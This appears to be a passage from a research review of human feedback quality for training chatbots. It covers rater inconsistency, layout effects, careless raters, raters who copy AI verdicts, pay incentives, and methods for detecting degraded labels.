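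Studies of single systems conflict on whether slower responses get better or worse ratings. Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot to start answering. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and useful, and participants often took a delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that slower replies made virtual characters seem less competent in spoken conversations. A pause may seem more awkward in speech than before a written answer.

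When raters compare two stored answers, the effect of instant delivery should mostly cancel out. It would matter if a developer compared a new model's live answers with an old model's stored ones, because the new model would have an advantage unrelated to its text.

There is less evidence on compar:IA's other two suspected influences. *What Wins a Vote* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes and found that bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable association with winning. This is only a correlation, and better answers may simply use more of both. Careless reading is unmeasured because the votes do not record whether a visitor read both answers.

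### Choosing a layout without a gold label

When a question has a gold label, a developer can find the best layout by testing which one leads the most raters to choose that label. For example, a pharmacist can say which answer about ibuprofen is correct. Developers can't test layouts this way when raters judge whether a tweet is offensive or a reply is too blunt, because those questions have no gold label.

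Kern and colleagues interpret the differences between layouts in two ways. The differences are errors if every tweet has a true label. If the layouts are equally valid, each one measures a slightly different concept, so a developer who changes the layout also changes what the model learns to detect.

The instructions in their experiment give some support to the second reading. They defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, but also said that a tweet could contain both. Someone who saw both options on one screen might follow the definition and tick only "hate speech" for a hateful tweet. Someone who saw the question about offensive language on its own might answer yes, which the instructions also allowed. This could explain why the single screen produced fewer offensive-language labels, but not why it also produced fewer hate-speech labels.

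If the layouts measure different concepts, the developer has to decide which concept the system needs. A filter meant to hide everything offensive needs a separate question about whether each post is offensive, hateful or not. Comparisons help detect small differences between chatbot answers, but users normally see one answer at a time. Termignon and colleagues point out that comparing two answers can hide how good each one is on its own, including whether it is complete or safe.

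Repeating items under each layout would show which one gives more stable labels, but stable labels can still measure the wrong thing. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in one project, so that no single layout determines the result. This makes the effect of layout visible. However, if the layouts measure different concepts, a model trained on the combined labels learns an average that may match none of them.

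## Ratings given without a settled preference

Rating forms usually require an answer, so a rater with no view on which of two replies is better still has to pick one, and the resulting label looks the same as one that reflects a real preference.

When raters have no preference, the damage depends on how they choose. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a view on a pair of answers, and 80% of those 60 favour answer A. If the other 40 choose at random, A wins about 68% of the time and still gets the higher score. If all 40 pick B because it is longer, A wins only 48% of the time and B gets the higher score.

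### No opinion, a new opinion or a different question

Survey researchers have studied answers given without a real opinion, which they call non-attitudes, for about sixty years. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI ratings and gives a likely example from the PRISM dataset, where ratings run from 1 to 100. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to reconcile with a single opinion of the greeting.

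The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. A PRISM participant scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The same person can find that answer balanced when thinking about fairness and evasive when wanting a straight reply.

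Bansal and colleagues found a possible parallel when they had raters score answers sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The two sets of scores gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Raters gave scores in both tasks, so the usual switch from scoring to choosing cannot explain the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities when they see two answers together, although some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement.

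Raters can also have firm preferences but understand the question differently. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one reply explains how to claim benefits while the other offers sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the first, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks the second. Each would make the same choice next week, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding.

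### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They classed every inconsistency on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as a non-attitude. This largely follows from their method, which relied on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

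Some of the repeats may have occurred within a single turn. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to the original study, that after the first turn of a conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model at each turn. A model can easily produce the same short reply twice, and a participant who saw two identical replies may have scored one higher just to separate them. Participants also could not see the numbers behind the scale, yet four of the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. Some of those scores may come from sliders that participants never moved.

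Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem, because most of the pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt, which people had good reason to score differently. The researchers count about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, and most begin with three or four models answering the same prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so these opening answers could account for most of the 44,000.

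In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts make essentially the same request in different words. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The averages indicate whether these differences cancel out. Between two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average only moved from 48.2 to 49.3, so the wording produced mostly random error. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed by that much and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording had a systematic effect.

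### What removing inconsistent raters removes

The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. They measured inconsistency by taking each person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating

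`inconsistency = variance within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings`

A value near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random from everything they rated. Most people scored below 1. Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median and compared majority verdicts from repeated samples of five people, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm.

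The details make the effect look smaller. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The paper's appendix reports that the verdict flips on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half votes and on 11 when only the less consistent half does. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts.

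There are no gold labels for harm, so it is also unclear whether the new verdicts are better. The more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the totals towards permissiveness. But their measure compares ratings of different prompts, which may deserve different ratings. One PluriHarms prompt asks which household items people misuse for self-injury, so that the user can avoid the risks, and another asks a similar question without giving a protective reason. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 has no variance on that theme and counts as perfectly consistent, while a rater who considers the user's purpose and gives the first prompt 40 and the second 80 counts as less consistent. People who rate nearly everything on a theme close to 100 also have little room to vary, which could account for part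 of the link between consistency and severity.

Even a measure based on true repeats can penalise people who find a question hard. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices twice in every session, in a random order and with the patients' positions shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. They were less stable on difficult choices, and people who weighed more factors were less stable than those who relied on a few. Slower responses were also slightly less stable. Choosing between patients is more serious than choosing between chatbot answers, but if the pattern carries over, filtering raters for stability would favour those who use simple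 rules.

Some of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer factors over the sessions. They may have grown tired, which would make their early choices the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which happened from the choices alone. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

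### Defending a rejected answer

People sometimes explain a choice they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu repeated the experiment with AI answers in the study that also trained reward models on swapped labels.

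Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, a new page displayed one answer on its own, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. AI models then sorted the written reasons by which answer they matched, and Wu checked the results by hand:

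| Written reason | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Matched the answer the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the rejected answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

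This is good evidence that written reasons are a poor check on a label. A rater who clicks the wrong button may then write a sensible defence of the wrong answer. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, swapped choices also influenced what people chose afterwards, so defending a misclick might affect a rater's later labels.

Wu goes further and argues that annotators' preferences are unstable to begin with, but the experiment does not establish this. A participant could have chosen an answer for good reasons and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts it was, since the page showed only one of them. Others may have assumed the page was right, or noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Of the 111 reasons that matched one answer or the other, 62% matched the original choice, which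 suggests that the choice had some basis. Testing whether first choices are arbitrary requires presenting the same pair again without a swap, which Wu leaves to future work.

### Asking the same person again

Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated 68% of their choices after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a changed choice, so outright reversals may be rarer than these figures suggest.

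People also change their answers on related tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later relabelled them. Their chance-corrected agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. Some of those changes may be improvements, since the annotators were learning the task.

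The longest interval is in PRISM-X, for which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Participants saw the descriptions of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it, mostly in small ways. Confirming an old description is a much easier test than rating the same answers again, and Wu's experiment suggests that people readily accept a statement presented as their own.

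The participants also talked to four chatbots at once, then scored and ranked them. They gave the same chatbot their highest score and first rank 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In nearly a third of cases, participants chose a different favourite when ranking than when scoring, even within one sitting.

### Clear comparisons and weak preferences

Many comparisons have a clear answer. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Without a tie option, many of those ties would have become guesses. When both people picked a winner, their agreement averaged 0.68 after correction for chance, though this looks somewhat better because the researchers had dropped a sixth person who agreed less with the others.

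In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, where coin flips would give 25%. The same figure would result if 44% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the experts guessed on the rest, though real pairs surely don't divide so cleanly. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

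Inconsistent ratings may also reflect a weak preference, which is still useful. A rater who picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time favours A, and the Bradley-Terry formula represents this as a score gap of 1.10. If the rater's choices are independent, two of them will match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The 20% error rate implied by the three-day repeats may therefore overstate the mistakes. Some of those choices may come from raters who weakly prefer the other answer, and averaging many labels would recover the strength of that preference.

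Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, but point out that it holds only if there is a preference to recover and the variation does not depend on wording or order. Suppose a rater prefers A under three wordings of the question and B under a fourth. A project that uses only the fourth wording will collect labels for B every time, and collecting more labels will not uncover the preference for A.

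PRISM offers some evidence that ratings contain more than noise. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants differed stably in how much they rewarded features such as length, which would not happen if people scored answers arbitrarily. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled 2023 ratings and another that also adapted to each person. When participants compared four first replies two years later, they chose the pooled model's reply 28.5% of the time, the personalised model's 31.8%, and the untuned model's 22.0%. The old ratings therefore still partly predicted what people liked. But the tuned models' replies were also longer and more flattering, and much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

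## Careless rating and raters who use AI to do the work

Some raters who could judge an answer well don't make the effort. They click at random, follow a shortcut or ask a chatbot which answer is better. The buyer pays for careful reading but receives only the rater's choice, which doesn't show whether the rater spent ten seconds or ten minutes on it.

### The choice between careful and careless work

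Suppose a rater earns $3 per comparison. Reading both answers and checking their claims takes 12 minutes, so a careful rater earns $15 an hour. A careless rater spends three minutes and earns $60 an hour. If the buyer has a 10% chance of catching the careless rater in any given hour, the careless rater still earns more on average unless being caught would lose them more than $450 (the extra $45 an hour divided by 0.10).

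The $450 is about a week's pay for the US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. A rater who expects months of work has far more than that to lose, but one whose project is about to end may not.

Dismissing careful raters by mistake weakens the deterrent against carelessness. If careful raters face a 4% chance of dismissal each hour, carelessness adds only six percentage points to the risk, and the loss from dismissal would have to exceed $750 to deter it. When tasks are scarce, rushing may bring raters more free time but no more money. Two-thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when there were none.

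The calculation also assumes that raters care only about pay, which is often untrue. In Hata and colleagues' experiment, workers averaged at least 93% accuracy even when the project accepted anyone who scored above 70%.

### Higher pay, hourly pay and bonuses

A higher rate per task rewards careful and careless work equally, so it's unsurprising that several early experiments found it made people complete more tasks without doing them better. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found an exception in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.50 to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article. Some also got an unconditional extra dollar, and others got the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no extra pay.

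Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar worked because workers feared that the buyer would reject poor work and pay nothing. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

`p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) - c(q)`

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of the chance of getting each payment. If careful work raises the perceived chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, the extra care is worth 7.5 cents when the pay is $0.50 and 22.5 cents when it is $1.50. If payment is certain, a higher base rate gives no reason to take more care. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

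The conditional bonus was cheaper, averaging $0.97 per worker in total compared with $1.50. But a five-cent bonus had little effect, and even a $1 bonus did not clearly help people transcribe handwriting or heavily accented speech. Workers who spent longer on those tasks did no better either, so they probably weren't limited by effort. A bonus may therefore persuade a rater to check a citation, but it can't make up for a lack of pharmacology knowledge.

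*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of a bonus had no effect by itself, but that when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A buyer who cuts rates halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels after the cut.

Hourly pay removes the reward for speed. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, asked 356 workers to look for planets in graphs of stars' brightness, where a planet passing in front of its star causes a brief dip. They had added simulated dips to some graphs, so they knew the correct answers. Pay never depended on accuracy, and averaged between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour under all three schemes:

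| Payment | Seconds per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per dip marked | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Per minute | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid by the minute were the most accurate on both measures, but each graph cost about 40% more than when workers were paid per graph. People paid per dip marked more dips than the others, including more false ones, while people paid per graph missed the most dips in the hardest graphs. Mao and colleagues suggest that someone paid per dip may come to "see" more dips without being dishonest. A rater paid for each fault found in a chatbot's answer could develop the same bias.

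Clear instructions may improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people judge whether building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. The chance of a £3 bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% and made people 27% slower. People given exact rules, such as the maximum height of a doorstep, were 85.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% for those given a general standard. The comparison favours the rules, because a researcher had used them to decide the correct answers. But a developer with firm criteria also judges ratings against those criteria, and raters can't apply them without seeing them.

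Bonuses are harder to design for preference labels because there is often no gold label to compare them with. A developer can pay raters for agreeing with each other instead, but this rewards them for guessing what others will choose. If most raters prefer long answers, a rater who wants the bonus should choose the long answer too.

Careless work can also make cheap labels expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students' examples cost $68.75 per 100.

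### What careless labels do to the data

The harm depends on how careless raters choose. Suppose one answer is short and correct and the other is long and wrong, and 65% of careful raters pick the correct one. If three raters in ten are careless, the overall results are:

| What the careless raters do | Share of all raters choosing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Click at random | 60.5% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 45.5% |
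| Copy a chatbot that chooses correctly | 75.5% |
| Copy a chatbot that chooses wrongly | 45.5% |

Raters who click at random shrink the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, and raters who always prefer longer answers can reverse it. Copying a chatbot's judgements improves the labels on items the chatbot gets right but adds systematic errors where it is biased. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often favoured jargon and vagueness that people disliked. If raters copied a chatbot with similar preferences, any reward model trained on their labels would learn those preferences too.

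Labels that raters copy from an AI system can look unusually reliable. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call an AI system's answer a "cheap signal", meaning one that a worker can get with little effort. Cheap signals can agree more closely than careful human judgments do, especially if they come from models that learned from similar data. Inter-rater agreement may therefore rise as raters stop reading the outputs they are supposed to judge.

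Written justifications offer limited protection, because a chatbot can write those too. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes two participants who gave identical accounts of keeping up with their studies through library resources, free materials and study groups. Either account could have passed for personal experience on its own.

### Dismissals and sabotage

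The clearest public account of chatbot raters using AI is Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), which 404 Media published in September. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI provided what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor described the job as joyless and said they had "needed a little boost".

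One document tells the people who review contractors' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They should instead look for signs such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They should not tell contractors what made them suspicious, and they are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar.

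Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This statement and the documents support the account of a ban and dismissals. But only anonymous testimony supports the claim that dismissals are frequent, and neither Mercor nor the documents provided a figure showing what share of labels came from AI.

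A fourth anonymous contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either ignored the answers and chose at random, or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. This is one person's unconfirmed account, so it shows little about how common sabotage is.

A saboteur, who deliberately picks the worse answer, does more damage than someone who clicks at random. Suppose a careful rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. A random clicker picks it 50% of the time, and a saboteur with the careful rater's ability picks it 20% of the time. Replacing a careful rater with a saboteur therefore lowers the rate of better choices in that position by 60 percentage points, twice the drop from a random clicker. If one rater in a hundred were a saboteur and the rest were careful, the better answer's overall share of votes would fall only from 80% to 79.4%. The contractor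 also doubted that their choices made much difference among hundreds of raters.

An earlier case involved Scale AI's work for Google. Internal documents described a flood of gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which summarises an investigation by Inc. Former contractors said that many of the people responsible were still paid. Scale AI disputed the report and said it removed spam before delivering work to customers. Supervisors on that project had been advised to use AI-detection software, which the document on the OpenAI projects now forbids.

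### How many crowdworkers use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates that 33–46% of workers in a Mechanical Turk task used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. The estimate is based on the workers' keystrokes and on software trained to recognise AI-written summaries.

About a month later, the same task on the research platform Prolific gave estimates of 33–35%. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tried to discourage AI use among 720 new participants. Directly asking them not to use it and showing the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy the text, together cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The strictest tests, such as whether someone had finished impossibly fast, identified 31 participants as AI users,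 but only 11 of them admitted it.

Self-reports give a similar figure. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. If participants often hid their AI use, the true figure was higher.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text, 44 had seen responses they believed AI had written. Those with more than five years' experience reported this more often (60%). These are shares of researchers, not of responses, so they don't show how much of the data came from AI. Researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part, but others may have overlooked AI use. Nine of the 155 respondents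 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Most of these measurements concern free text, where AI use leaves clues. The 44 researchers most often noticed a typical AI writing style or unusually fast work, and some noticed leftover formatting or near-identical answers from different people. A choice between two answers has no style or formatting, and honest raters often make the same choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that software for detecting AI-written text is therefore poorly suited to such tasks. If the rater also writes a justification, AI-like wording may mean only that a chatbot wrote up the rater's own choice.

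The rate of AI use for preference labels could be higher or lower than a third. Clicking a button takes less effort than writing a summary, so a rater comparing two short replies has little reason to use a chatbot. But a rater comparing two long reports could save half an hour of reading by pasting both into one.

### When a rater's use of AI is harmless

AI assistance does little harm if the rater would have made the same choice without it. For example, a rater who has already decided can safely use a chatbot to correct the grammar of a written explanation. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when crowdworkers could acceptably use AI. Of the 120 who answered, 22 mentioned editing or grammar, while 14 said never. Translation is riskier because a translated answer can sound more or less confident than the original.

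Using AI to look up facts can improve a label. A rater checking an answer about ibuprofen who asks a chatbot and then reads the source it cites may catch an error they would otherwise have missed. If the rater trusts the chatbot without reading the source, and the chatbot makes the same mistake as the answer, the rater will approve the mistake.

Banning AI can also make some of the work worse. In the Prolific experiment, AI-written summaries kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for human ones, though the AI-written summaries were also more alike. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked people not to use AI, even the summaries that appeared human-written kept fewer keywords. Allowing AI help can be worthwhile when a project needs only accurate answers to factual questions.

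Copying an AI system's verdict is most harmful when the developer needs an independent human opinion. Suppose a developer uses an AI judge to score answers and hires people to check the judge. If a quarter of them secretly copy the judge's verdicts, and the rest agree with it 60% of the time, measured agreement rises to 70% even though the judge hasn't improved. Even if the copied verdicts are correct, they don't provide the independent check the developer paid for. The developer could leave those labels out of the comparison if raters disclosed their AI use, but raters who expect to be fired for it have a strong reason not to.

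## How to detect degraded feedback

A developer can look for bad labels by planting questions with known answers, asking raters the same question twice, or searching the labels and their timing for suspicious patterns. Most of these checks detect inattention well but are much worse at detecting errors that raters share, because they usually compare raters with themselves or with each other.

### Gold questions

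Suppose a rater sees 20 gold questions during a job and needs 16 right answers to pass. If the rater gets each one right with probability p, the chance of exactly k right answers is

`C(20, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(20 - k)`

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k are right. Adding this up for k from 16 to 20 gives the chance of passing. A longer test separates raters better:

| Rater's accuracy | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 83 of 100 |
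|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 75% | 41% | 4% |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | almost never |

The 20-question test removes raters who guess, but it passes four in ten of those who get a quarter of their labels wrong. If raters take a new test every week, even a good rater who is right 90% of the time has a 36% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks.

Good gold questions are expensive, because buyers mostly hire raters for tasks whose answers are hard to establish. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that a small pool of gold questions soon repeats, and workers flag the ones they recognise. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can then answer only those questions carefully.

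Easy gold questions cannot reveal errors that occur only on difficult items. Suppose a rater gets 95% of obvious comparisons right, but only 40% of those in which the wrong answer is subtle or persuasive. If the test has 20 obvious gold questions and the pass mark is 16, this rater passes 99.7% of the time. Yet if three in ten real pairs are difficult, the rater judges only about 79% of real pairs correctly. Replacing 6 of the obvious questions with difficult ones still lets the rater pass 56% of the time on the combined score. The developer has to score the difficult questions separately and include enough of them to do so. Hosking and colleagues' raters passed more than 97% of their attention checks and still missed most of the false statements in assertive answers.

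Developers have a reason to prefer easy gold questions, since the answers must be beyond dispute. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold questions for preference raters need near-certain answers and should look like ordinary items. They propose choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

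Liu and colleagues tested this on 90 raters. Some of the gold questions were realistic pairs on which the reward model was most confident, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold question right were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than raters who missed at least one, and the difference was larger for the realistic questions. But the method may favour pairs that a rater can get right with a shortcut. If the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, it will prefer the longer answer in many of the selected pairs, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will do well. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected pairs, which would remove wrong answers but not add subtle questions.

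When raters earn a bonus for reaching a fixed pass mark, adding gold questions makes the result more predictable, so a calculating rater can reduce effort until their work is just above the mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of bonus with one that rises steadily with measured quality, and calculates how much the developer loses by not being able to observe quality directly. With n monitored labels, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n under the steadily rising one. Going from 100 to 400 monitored labels therefore cuts the loss by a little over half with the pass-or-fail bonus and by three-quarters with the other. Real raters may be less calculating, since the workers Hata and colleagues studied stayed well above a lenient threshold.

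### Repeats, swapped answers and reworded questions

A repeat-item check compares two labels that the same rater gave to the same pair. It needs no gold label, so it works for questions of taste. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges a share η of pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. Even a careful rater may change their mind, which the model treats as a fresh coin flip with probability δ. The chance that the two labels match is then

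`1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2`

When tastes differ, asking raters to label the same pairs again can reveal carelessness much faster than comparing their labels with an expert's. Suppose that people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and that δ is 0.2. A rater who is careful on every pair matches their own earlier label 90% of the time, but matches an expert's only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because their tastes may differ. A rater who is careful on four out of five pairs matches 82% and 56.4% of the time, respectively. Distinguishing these two raters with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 200 repeats or about 10,000 comparisons with the expert.

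Real datasets contain some clearer pairs, which help the inspector. In a more optimistic calculation, Liu and colleagues also assumed that the inspector knows how people in general would divide on each pair. The inspector still needed 100 to 500 labels to assess one rater on three public datasets. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the labelling instead.

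The match rate does not show why a rater was inconsistent. The 68% that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured after three days corresponds to η(1 − δ) = 0.36. That could describe raters who were careful on 36% of pairs and never changed their minds, or raters who were always careful but often undecided. The formula also assumes careless raters click at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer matches every time and appears fully committed.

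Swapping the two answers when a pair is repeated, as *PARIKSHA* did for a tenth of its comparisons, can expose raters who choose by position. A rater who always clicks on the left looks consistent on ordinary repeats but picks a different answer on every swapped one. A rater who clicks at random changes answers on half of the swapped pairs, and one who chooses by length never changes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also included pairs of identical answers to test whether people noticed. Preference raters could take the same test if the form lets them mark a tie.

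The developer can also reword the question without changing its meaning and compare the scores. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to the same content after minimal changes in wording. A shift in the average score suggests systematic error, but it doesn't show which wording is better.

None of these checks detects a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. To find such raters, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or looking for items on which two groups disagree even though they agree on similar items. They also report inconsistency among raters who pass attention checks, so attention checks can't replace repeats.

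### Response times, runs and agreement over time

Response times can help identify careless rating, and recording them takes only a timestamp for each label. Two 300-word answers take a couple of minutes to read, so a choice made after 15 seconds is suspicious. *Careless responding detection revisited* cites survey experiments in which response times were very effective at separating careful from careless people. A developer can also check when a rater's pace changes. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) warns that attentive people also speed up if later questions are shorter, so seconds per word is a better measure than seconds per item.

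Analysts sometimes discard annotation times that could help detect careless work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* dropped times under one minute as presumed skips and times over 20 minutes as presumed breaks. That is sensible for estimating a normal pace, but the short times are worth examining for carelessness. Long times don't prove care, since a rater who copies from a chatbot can wait before clicking.

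Runs of identical labels can reveal a rater who keeps pressing the same button. Survey researchers call the length of the longest run the longstring index, but *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* reports disagreement over the cut-off. One study recommended treating runs of more than seven as careless, while another researcher found any cut-off difficult to set. The right value depends on the task. If the software puts the better answer on a random side, a careful rater's choices of left and right look like coin flips, with a 54% chance of at least one run longer than seven in 200 comparisons. This check can't detect a rater who always chooses the longer answer, because that rater's runs are about as long as a careful rater's.

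Plotting inter-rater agreement for each batch can reveal a decline that is not visible in the overall figure, as it did in the Setswana study. Agreement may also fall because the items became harder, so it helps to include a few of the same items in every batch. If all the raters drift in the same direction, agreement stays level, and only the repeated items or fresh labels from outside the group would show the change.

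### Comparison with untimed experts

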